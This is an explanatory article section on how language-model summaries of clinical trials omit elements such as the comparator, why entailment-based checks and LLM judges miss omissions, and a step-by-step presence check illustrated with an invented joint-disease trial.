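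Each question must make sense to someone who has read only the summary. "How did the placebo group do?" would puzzle a reader who didn't know there was a placebo group, but "What did the researchers compare the drug with?" would make sense for any trial. Question-and-answer pairs therefore work well for a missing comparator, because they point out an omission that readers tend not to notice.

Models were much better at answering such questions than at working out which ones to ask. When GPT-4 had to find the losses itself, 94% of its answers were fully correct, but it missed 68% of the losses that the annotators had noted. A system that checked the source one fact at a time still missed 57%. Part of the shortfall reflects differences of opinion, since the annotators agreed only moderately on which sentences had lost something. The method is promising, but Trienes and colleagues didn't test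 whether the pairs help readers.

A tool could check every summary with the same few questions about the population, the comparator and the results. It would miss unusual omissions, but it wouldn't need a model to detect on its own that the placebo was missing, which is the hardest step.

### Gaps in the source

If an abstract never mentions the comparator, no prompt can make a model keep it in a summary of that abstract. The obvious remedy is to give the model more of the trial report. Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026) tried this on a large scale in *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the abstracts of 651 surgical trials published between 2005 and 2025, using text from the full articles. They prompted it to include items from the CONSORT checklist where the source contained them and not to invent anything. GPT-4o then scored the original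 and rewritten abstracts on 14 items, for a maximum of 25 points.

The originals averaged 9.1 points, compared with 16.5 for the 250-word rewrites and 17.1 for the 300-word rewrites. The next table shows the average score, as a percentage of the maximum, on the items closest to the elements discussed here.

| Item | Original | 250 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 51.3% | 86.2% | 88.2% |
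| Intervention and comparator | 65.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% |
| Primary outcome, as planned | 50.2% | 88.0% | 89.6% |
| Results and size of effect | 62.0% | 80.5% | 81.8% |
| Harms | 37.3% | 79.6% | 83.6% |
| Number of people analysed | 21.7% | 45.7% | 53.1% |

The rewrites combined a fuller source with a checklist, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The fuller source probably isn't enough by itself. Abiola and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT wrote abstracts from full trial reports. Those abstracts met substantially fewer of the CONSORT requirements than the originals, although readers found them easier.

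The scores also don't show whether the added information was correct. An item counts if it is present, so an abstract with the wrong number of deaths could get full marks. Experts inspected samples while developing the system, but nobody checked the numbers across the 651 trials, so the paper gives no error rate.

GPT-4o also graded the abstracts it had rewritten. Its scores agreed moderately well with those of two experts on 20 published abstracts (0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.86), but the study includes no similar comparison for the rewritten ones.

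The rise in the score for harms is particularly hard to interpret. In some places the paper describes the input as the full text, but its account of the main experiment mentions only the original abstract and the article's introduction and methods. If the model didn't receive the results section, it is unclear where it found so much new information about harms. The rewrites may have received credit for stating that the source gave no information on harms. GPT-4o may also have invented some of the information or scored too generously. In a preliminary set of five abstracts, it gave full marks for harms to two in which the experts had found nothing.

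There is moderate evidence that a model can write a more complete abstract when it has more of the report and a list of items to include, but no good evidence yet about how many errors come with the extra detail.

The average reading level of the rewrites also fell from grade 13.9 to 12.8 in the shorter version, so a text can be made slightly simpler without losing elements. But grade 12.8 is still far too hard for a fifth grader, and much simpler summaries might lose some.

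### Word limits

Length seems to matter less than expected. Rewrites with a 250-word limit averaged 219 words, compared with 262 for the original abstracts, and still scored 7.4 points higher. Raising the limit to 300 words added only 0.7 points, with the biggest gains in reporting how many people were randomised and analysed.

Extra room doesn't prevent a model from losing details. In the InfoLossQA study, GPT-4 lost details even though its simplified texts were only about 13% shorter than the source abstracts, averaging 271 tokens against 312.

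This is moderate evidence that word limits aren't the main cause of omissions in summaries of 200 to 300 words. It may not apply to much shorter summaries, which none of these studies tested while holding the model and prompt constant. Llama-2 wrote the shortest summaries in FACTPICO and scored worst, but it was also a weaker model than GPT-4.

### Randomness in the output

A language model writes a summary one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with assigned probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely candidate. At 0 it always picks the most likely one, and at 0.7 its choices vary more.

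In the 400 summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee collected at temperature 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If half of the summaries at 0.7 had generalised conclusions, about 19% would at 0. Anyone building a summarising tool can easily change the temperature, but people who use a chatbot's website usually can't.

The result is moderate evidence about broad wording but little evidence about missing elements. A temperature of 0 makes a model's output consistent, so if the most likely summary of an abstract leaves out the placebo, the model will leave it out every time. Williams ran all three models at 0 and still found many unsupported claims.

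### Training on human preferences

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that newer models may have often generalised more because of how they were trained. After a model's initial training on text, developers commonly train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Raters may prefer a confident answer that applies to everybody over a careful one about 800 people with severe disease, in which case the training will reward answers that drop the qualifications.

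Raters who see only the answers also can't tell which ones left out a placebo group, so the training may do little to discourage that omission.

The hypothesis is plausible, and Peters and Chin-Yee cite research in which training on human preferences made models express unwarranted confidence, but their study didn't test it. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which was available only as a research preview, produced fewer generalised summaries than the finished ChatGPT-4o (41 against 65). This is weak evidence because the preview model may already have been trained the same way. Developers train most commercial chatbots, including Claude, on human preferences, so the method alone can't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so much better than ChatGPT-4o.

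Other explanations are possible. Scientific papers often generalise beyond their samples, and models may learn from them to do the same. Ratings collected by Peters and colleagues suggested that models may also associate generics with strong evidence, which they could have learned from the text they were first trained on, from later training or from both. A proper test of the effect of preference training would have the same model summarise the same abstracts before and after it. Nobody has yet published such a test for trial summaries.

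### A template for the invented trial

Users have no control over how a model was trained, but they can change the prompt. The template below applies the better-supported findings to the invented trial of a joint-disease drug. In the first step, the model fills in a required field for each element and writes "not reported" if the source lacks the information.

| Field | Instruction | Filled in for the invented trial |
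|---|---|---|
| Population | Copy the source's wording, including age, severity and earlier treatment | 800 people with a severe form of a chronic joint disease. Age and earlier treatment: not reported |
| Intervention | Give the name, dose and duration | A new drug for a year. Dose: not reported |
| Comparator | Copy the source's wording, and add any treatment that both groups received | A placebo for a year. Shared treatment: not reported |
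| Outcomes | List them all and mark the primary one | Relief from pain, and severe flares needing hospital treatment. Primary outcome: not reported |
| Results | For every outcome, give both groups' figures, the difference and its confidence interval | Pain relief: 52% on the drug, 49% on placebo (+3 points, −3.9 to 9.9). Flares: 8% and 14% (−6 points, −10.3 to −1.7) |
| Harms | Give both groups' figures | Not reported |

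Copying the wording for the population and the comparator keeps words such as "severe" and "placebo" from disappearing before anyone can check them. The evidence for this is weak and comes mainly from FACTPICO, but copying has no drawback at this stage because patients won't read the table.

The Trial Files prompt required the model to leave out anything missing from the abstract, so if a summary has no comparator, readers can't tell whether the abstract didn't give one or the model dropped it. If the model writes "not reported" instead, readers can check that against the source. This also lets the model fill in a required field without inventing an answer, though Williams's results show that some models will still invent things.

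In the second step, the model rewrites the table for patients:

> For a year, 800 people with severe joint disease took either a new drug or a placebo (a dummy treatment). Fewer people on the drug had a sudden worsening that needed hospital treatment (8 in 100, compared with 14 in 100 on the placebo). The true difference could be from about 2 to 10 fewer people in 100. The trial did not clearly show whether the drug relieves pain. About 52 in 100 people on the drug had relief, compared with 49 in 100 on the placebo. The source does not report side effects.

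Finding losses and explaining them may work better as separate steps. When Trienes and colleagues had GPT-4 do both in a single prompt, half of its answers contained a lot of unexplained jargon, compared with 28% for the system that divided the work into stages. They suspect that the single prompt gave GPT-4 too much to do at once.

Last, someone compares the rewrite with the table, one field at a time. "People with joint disease" would fail the check because it drops "severe". "The drug does not relieve pain" would fail because the interval includes a benefit of up to about ten points. Deleting the sentence about side effects would also fail, since a patient might take silence to mean there weren't any. The table also needs checking against the source, because a mistake there will pass into the rewrite.

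A second model could do some of this checking, within the limits of automatic tests, but there is a case for leaving the final edit to a person. Abiola and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 edited researchers' conference abstracts. Reviewers rated its versions below the originals, but rated highest the versions the researchers made by choosing among its edits.

None of the studies above tested this template as a whole. A fair test would have the same model summarize the same abstracts with and without the template. Reviewers who don't know which summaries used it would then count the missing and invented elements in each.

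## Why automatic checks miss omissions

Comparing a summary with its source by hand takes time and some medical training, so developers and researchers often use software instead. Most of that software checks whether the source supports each sentence in the summary, so it misses information that the summary leaves out.

### Two scores for one summary

An entailment check is an automatic test of whether the source supports each sentence of a summary. A language model estimates the probability that each sentence follows from the source, and the summary's score is the average:

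entailment score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Suppose a summary has n sentences and its score, E, is the average of their probabilities. Deleting a sentence with probability p changes the score by (E − p) / (n − 1). The score therefore stays the same if the sentence's probability is average, falls slightly if it is above average, and rises if it is below average.

A coverage score starts from a list of facts in the source and gives the share of them that the summary contains.

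One misleading summary of the invented joint-disease trial read, "Researchers compared the drug with a placebo in 800 people with severe joint disease, looking at pain relief and severe flares. The drug reduced severe flares from 14% to 8%." A complete version would add a third sentence, such as "It did not clearly relieve pain better than the placebo (52% against 49%)." Suppose an entailment model gives these three sentences probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, the last slightly lower because it interprets the trial's figures instead of just repeating them. Averaging the probabilities gives the complete summary a score of 0.94 and the misleading one 0.96.

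Coverage here refers to seven facts: the severe joint disease, the drug, the placebo, the two outcomes and the result for each outcome. The table adds two summaries for comparison. The single sentence about 52% of patients having relief scores 0.97, and the complete summary with an invented sentence, "The drug is safe for children", scores 0.02.

| Summary | Entailment score | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
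| Complete | 0.94 | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Without the pain result | 0.96 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Only "52% had relief" | 0.97 | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Complete, plus an invented claim | 0.71 | 7 of 7 (100%) |

The entailment check ranks the complete summary below both summaries with omissions. But it catches the invented claim, which the coverage score misses, so developers need both checks.

The probabilities are made up, but whatever their exact values, deleting a sentence that is less well supported than the average raises the score. Deleting sentences about null results may be especially likely to raise it, because those sentences often need some interpretation.

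### Scoring rules that hide omissions

Williams automatically scored the 1,800 summaries in *Faithful by Design* with a check of this kind, using a small model, DeBERTa-v3-small, to compare every sentence with the trial's registry record. The average entailment score was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores this low suggest that the checker caught real faults but also often failed to recognise legitimate rewording.

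Williams then gave the summarising models extra research abstracts as background, and the average score rose by 0.0125. The increase was statistically significant, but we can't tell from it whether the summaries became more complete. By the formula above, a summary of eight sentences with an average of 0.19 would gain about as much if the model dropped one sentence that scored 0.10. There is no sign that the models did this, but we couldn't detect it from the score alone.

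The seven fields in each record also did not include one for the comparator. If "placebo" appeared at all, it was in the trial's title, description, list of interventions or results. A coverage check would therefore have had to find the comparator in those fields before it could check whether the summary mentioned it.

The human annotator considered missing outcomes and selective reporting when marking 51 of these summaries. The entailment score correlated only weakly with the overall marks (0.30, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53).

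Williams also used the software to estimate how far each sentence contradicted the record, and found that summaries with more apparent contradiction tended to get better marks for balanced reporting. Williams takes this as evidence that the contradiction score is sensitive to one-sided reporting. But in that case summaries with more apparent contradiction should get worse marks for balance, so the interpretation seems wrong unless Williams reversed one of the scales, which the paper doesn't mention. The software may wrongly count disappointing results as contradictions, and balanced summaries include those results. If so, a developer who used the score to choose between summaries would favour those that omit disappointing results.

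The scoring rule can hide omissions even when a person does the checking. In the Trial Files newsletter's late-2025 hallucination check, the annotator marked a missing element "NA", which didn't count as an error. Zorcic and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 6.7% for the comparator, or two summaries in 30. If ten of the 30 had left the comparator out, two of the 20 that included it would have been wrong, or 10%, but the published rate would still have been 6.7%. If all 30 had left it out, the rate would have been zero.

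This is a reasonable way to count hallucinations, which was the team's aim, but it is misleading if a reader takes 6.7% as the share of summaries with a comparator problem. The same paper's test of prompts used a stricter rule that required an element to be both present and correct. That rule is a better model for checking trial summaries.

### Metrics tested against expert ratings

FACTPICO includes experts' ratings of each element, so automatic scores can be tested against them. The experts gave lower ratings for comparators than for the treatments under test. Joseph and colleagues tried four established metrics and several LLM judges, which are language models that grade another model's text.

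They measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which compares how the metric and the experts order each pair of summaries, with an adjustment for ties. It is 1 if the two orders always agree and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Method | What it scored | Agreement with experts on the comparator |
|---|---|---|
| DAE | Whole summary | 0.123 |
| AlignScore | Whole summary | 0.140 |
| QAFactEval | Whole summary | 0.176 |
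| QuestEval | Whole summary | 0.177 |
| GPT-4 | Average of all elements | 0.341 |
| GPT-4, after extracting the elements | Average of all elements | 0.387 |
| GPT-4 | Comparator only | 0.506 |
| GPT-4, after extracting the elements | Comparator only | 0.575 |

AlignScore matches each summary sentence to the closest part of the abstract and averages the results, much like the entailment score above. QuestEval and QAFactEval use questions and answers.

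Comparing QuestEval's 0.177 directly with GPT-4's 0.575 would be unfair, because the first figure sets a score for the whole summary against the experts' rating of one element. A summary that described everything well except the comparator would deserve a fairly good overall score, so even a perfect overall metric wouldn't track the comparator rating closely. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not equivalent.

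The fairer comparison is between QuestEval, at 0.177, and GPT-4's average, at 0.341, which suggests that GPT-4 was the better judge. The rise from 0.341 to 0.506 comes instead from using GPT-4's ratings of the comparator alone, without averaging in its ratings of the population, the intervention, the outcome and the findings. The average hid much of what GPT-4 had detected about the comparator.

The figure rose again when GPT-4 first listed the elements of the abstract and of the summary, then compared the two lists. But for the findings, agreement fell from 0.561 to 0.506, perhaps because short extracts leave out context that a judge needs.

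Even 0.575 is far from reliable. GPT-4 with extraction agreed with the experts in 63% of pairs about which summary was better on the comparator, or that the two were equal. That GPT-4 model dates from 2023. Llama-2 and Mistral, smaller judges of the time, were useless for this purpose, with almost zero agreement on the comparator.

The judges' written explanations suggest that they miss omissions because they credit the summary with information that is only in the abstract. One summary described a trial of THC and CBD, two compounds in cannabis, without mentioning the placebo, and the expert marked the comparator as missing. Llama-2, which was also given the abstract, correctly identified the placebo as the comparator but then wrote that the summary mentioned it accurately. Mistral made a similar mistake with another trial when it praised the summary's description of the patients and listed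 details that were only in the abstract.

GPT-4 more often identified a gap but didn't count it as an error. It wrote that one summary of a surgical trial didn't specify adult patients, but that this "doesn't seem to be crucial information", and rated the population as accurate. The expert had complained that the patients' age and number were missing. Whether age mattered in that trial is debatable, but a judge with no fixed list of essential details can dismiss almost any omission as unimportant.

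### LLM judges and missing facts

The most thorough test of this weakness used consultation notes rather than trial summaries. Some doctors use AI "scribes" that listen to an appointment and draft the note, and companies use LLM judges to check the drafts. To find out what such judges can detect, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete according to a list of facts from the transcript. The other was the same note with a single error, which was a removed fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

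The eight judge designs tested all used a model from OpenAI's GPT family. In some, the judge was told to look only for unsupported content, and in others it was also told to look for missing information. It was asked for either a yes-or-no verdict or a score, either once or eight times.

The first measure was how often the judge scored the flawed note below the complete version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.50. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The same pattern appeared with a Gemini model as the judge. A judge from Fox and colleagues' own production system scored 0.52 on omissions.

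That test is easier than real use, where nobody has a complete version of the note to compare with. On single notes, none of the eight designs was usable. Those that used a yes-or-no question about completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete notes.

Doctors, by contrast, seem to catch omissions about as often as errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, and about the same share of planted errors. The task was different, so this is only a rough comparison.

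A judge can look up an added sentence in the transcript, but when asked "Is anything missing?", it has no particular fact to look for. Fox and colleagues therefore had a model list the facts in the transcript first, then check whether the note contained each one. This presence check did much better on a subset of 131 omissions.

| Method | How often the flawed note scored lower |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.57 |
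| One overall score, with the list of facts in the prompt | 0.63 |
| One overall score, with more room to reason | 0.67 |
| One overall score, with both | 0.70 |
| A separate verdict on each fact | 0.79 |

Giving the judge a list of facts accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.57 to 0.79. The rest comes from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. A judge that has the list but gives one overall score can still overlook a missing allergy because the rest of the note is good.

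Two versions of the presence check raised few enough false alarms to be usable. The first, a pipeline, lists the facts without seeing the note, rates how serious it would be to omit each one, checks whether the note contains them, and flags the note if any critical fact is absent. It detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. The second uses a single long prompt to have the model list and check the facts. It detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes, at about a tenth of the price. However, it produces only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact.

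These rates mean that a pass is weak reassurance. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 notes have an omission:

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed notes flagged | 74 | 111 |
| Complete notes flagged | 19 | 43 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 72% |
| Share of unflagged notes with an omission | 25% | 22% |

Thirty percent of the notes were flawed before any check, and a note that the pipeline passes still has a 25% chance of being flawed. A flag is worth following up, but a doctor shouldn't treat an unflagged note as complete.

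### Would trial summaries be easier to check?

Omissions are probably easier to detect in trial summaries than in consultation notes. Almost anything a patient mentions in a consultation might matter, and the pipeline extracted about 39 facts per note. A trial has a short list of important elements known in advance, so a checker can check for the comparator every time without first having to determine whether it matters.

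Fox and colleagues also had trouble deciding which facts were critical. When two leading models graded the same details without a written guide, they agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18). With a guide, two models reached a kappa of 0.66. For trials, the CONSORT requirements for abstracts already provide much of such a guide.

Plain language summaries rarely keep the source's wording, whereas the consultation notes in Fox and colleagues' test kept their medical language. Trienes and colleagues found that most losses in simplified abstracts came from information becoming vague, so a checker has to decide whether "people with joint disease" is close enough to "people with severe joint disease". None of these studies measured how often a presence check on trial summaries detects omissions or raises false alarms, so the 24.6% and 36.9% could be too low or too high for these summaries.

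### A weakness outside medicine

Language models also miss deletions in non-medical texts. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code, each with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which ones were missing.

Fu and colleagues gave language models a document and a copy with parts deleted, then asked them to identify what was missing. A person could do this by comparing the two versions line by line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, had an F1 score of 69.6%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2%. F1 falls when a model misses deletions or reports false ones. When the researchers instead inserted lines that didn't belong, the three models they tested found nearly all of them in poems and scored at least 86% on code.

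The researchers attribute missed omissions to attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of a text to the other parts. They argue that attention picks out text that is there, and a deleted line leaves nothing to pick out. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when they put a visible marker wherever they had removed something. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker would help a human reader too.

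Models also did worse at detecting omissions when fewer lines were missing. This is a problem for checking summaries, where leaving out a single detail, such as the placebo group, may be enough to mislead readers.

The results varied a lot with the material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 96% on sequences of numbers but only 40% on code. Many of the sequences went up or down in regular steps, so perhaps the model could predict the next number from the pattern. If so, this is encouraging for trial summaries, because what they should contain is also predictable.

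Nobody can mark an omission in an ordinary summary without already knowing what is missing. But every controlled trial has a comparator, so a developer can provide a "Comparator" field in advance, as in the writing template described earlier. If the field stays blank, the omission is visible.

### Deciding which omissions matter

Summaries are supposed to leave things out, so a checker that reported every missing fact would flag too much to be useful. Researchers have tried two ways of ranking omissions, again using patients' records rather than trials.

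In *MED-OMIT*, Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 list the facts in a doctor-patient conversation, identify those missing from a summary, and weight each by its importance. A critical fact counts as 1, an important one as 0.5 and any other as 0.1. In one example, a summary about a woman with fatigue left out five facts with a total weight of 1.8: her low haemoglobin (1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), and a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathing problems (0.1 each).

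The method also weights each fact by its effect on a list of possible diagnoses. A fact that is the only evidence for a diagnosis gets the full weight of 1, even if the diagnosis is unlikely. If four facts all point to the same underlying problem, each gets a quarter, because losing one of them does less harm. The method uses the higher of the two weights.

Three doctors agreed with GPT-4 in 80% of cases about whether a fact was missing, and in 89% about its importance. But GPT-4 had already filled in some of the answers, and the doctors only had to change the ones they disagreed with, which probably raised the agreement.

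The same idea works for trials if each fact is weighted by how much it affects the reader's conclusion rather than the diagnosis. The placebo group's 49% would get a weight of 1, and the number of hospitals would get 0.1 or 0.

The other approach learns what matters from human writers. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which sentences a clinician would include in a summary, using the records of thousands of hospital stays and the summaries clinicians had written of them. For a new patient, the model picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary. An LLM judge then looks for each one in the AI's summary and reports any that are missing.

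Two clinicians reviewed the top ten reported omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one of them confirmed 56.4% as meaningful, and both confirmed 28.4%. When GPT-5-mini replaced the trained model in judging importance, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. The review didn't measure how many omissions the system missed, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per patient to find out.

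Learning from human writers what a summary should include is riskier for trials, because published abstracts often leave out harms and details of the population. A model trained on those abstracts would learn to treat these facts as unimportant. Checking summaries against a fixed list of elements avoids this problem, at least for the elements that every trial has.

### A presence check, step by step

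The following procedure adapts these findings to a trial summary. A person can follow it, or a developer can give each step to a model.

1. **List the facts before looking at the summary.** Fill in the same fields as in the writing template, from the population to the harms, and write "not reported" where the source has nothing.
2. **Mark the critical facts.** A fact is critical if leaving it out would change what a reader concludes about the treatment. Doing this before reading the summary makes it harder to excuse a gap later.
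3. **Ask one question about each fact, using only the summary.** Hiding the source should prevent mistakes like Llama-2's, where the judge found the placebo in the abstract. Ask for the exact words that answer the question. If there are none, the fact is absent.
4. **Compare those words with the listed fact.** Mark the fact as present, partly present or absent.
5. **Flag the summary if any critical fact is absent or only partly present.** Do not average the verdicts.
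6. **Check every sentence of the summary against the source.** This is the entailment check, and it looks for invented or incorrect content.

Another of the earlier summaries of the invented trial reads, "In a trial of 800 people with joint disease, 8% of those on the drug had a severe flare, against 14% on a placebo."

| Question | Fact in the source | Words in the summary | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
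| Who took part? | People with severe joint disease | "people with joint disease" | Partly present |
| What was the treatment? | A new drug | "the drug" | Present |
| What did the researchers compare it with? | A placebo | "a placebo" | Present |
| What happened to pain? | Relief in 52% on the drug and 49% on placebo, no clear difference | None | Absent |
| What happened to severe flares? | 8% on the drug and 14% on placebo | "8% … against 14%" | Present |
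| What were the harms? | Not reported | None | Nothing to check |

The summary omits the word "severe" and the pain result, but an entailment check would still give its only sentence a high score. An editor can fix the summary by adding both.

Step 5 matters because an average score hardly separates complete notes from those with an omission. In Fox and colleagues' study, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate (2.1%), flagging notes by their average score detected 7.6% of those with omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact detected 20.6%. A trial has fewer facts, so each omission lowers the average more, but a pass mark of 80% would still pass the summary without the pain result, because it had six of the seven facts.

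### Where a presence check fails

The check can only detect omissions of facts on its list. If the abstract doesn't mention the comparator, the list will contain "not reported" for that item, and a summary that leaves it out will pass. A model can also miss a fact when it writes the list. In one test, Fox and colleagues' extraction recovered 646 of 650 facts that human authors had written down, but that was for lists that had already passed a review by other models.

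A summary can also name the comparator without presenting it as one. Llama-2's sentence about how well dexamethasone and diclofenac "worked together" names both drugs, so a check that only looks for names would mark the comparator as present. A better check is whether the summary states what the control group got, which that sentence doesn't. Similarly, a summary might mention a placebo in its first line and then report only that 52% of patients on the drug had relief. To catch this, the check has to look for both groups' results.

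Automatic checks have more trouble when a note repeats a fact. In 57 of the consultation notes, the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but a full restatement remained elsewhere, usually under another heading. The pipeline flagged none of these notes and the single prompt flagged four. Some of the notes may not need correcting, since a thorough reader could still find the fact. A three-sentence summary has little room for repetition, but a longer one could state the trial's age limit at the start and then omit it from a conclusion about "patients" in general.

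Presence checks are poor at finding invented content, as the coverage column in the first table suggests. When Fox and colleagues used the pipeline's coverage score on notes with added or altered content, it ranked the flawed note below its unflawed twin in only 66% of pairs, compared with 94% for the best ordinary judge and 98% for the single prompt. The procedure needs step 6 because presence checks often miss these errors.

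Marking too many facts as critical also makes the check useless. When Fox and colleagues let the pipeline flag a note for losing only a supporting fact, it detected 59% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 36% of the complete ones. Users who see that many false alarms will probably stop reading them.

Finally, error rates from one set of texts may not hold for another. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, including 87 in which a panel of models had verified an omission. The pipeline now detected 51.7% of those 87 and flagged 22.4% of the notes in which the panel had found nothing. The single prompt detected 85.1% and flagged 44.2%. Some of these false alarms may have been real omissions that the panel missed, since ordinary notes are less complete than the ones the researchers had built. After they reset the single prompt's threshold for these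 notes, it detected 32.2% and flagged 5.2%.

Anyone using a presence check on trial summaries should therefore test it on their own summaries. One way is to take summaries that an expert has confirmed as complete and delete the comparator from half of them, the word "severe" from some others, and a null result from a few more. Running the check on the altered and unaltered versions gives a detection rate for each element and a false-alarm rate.
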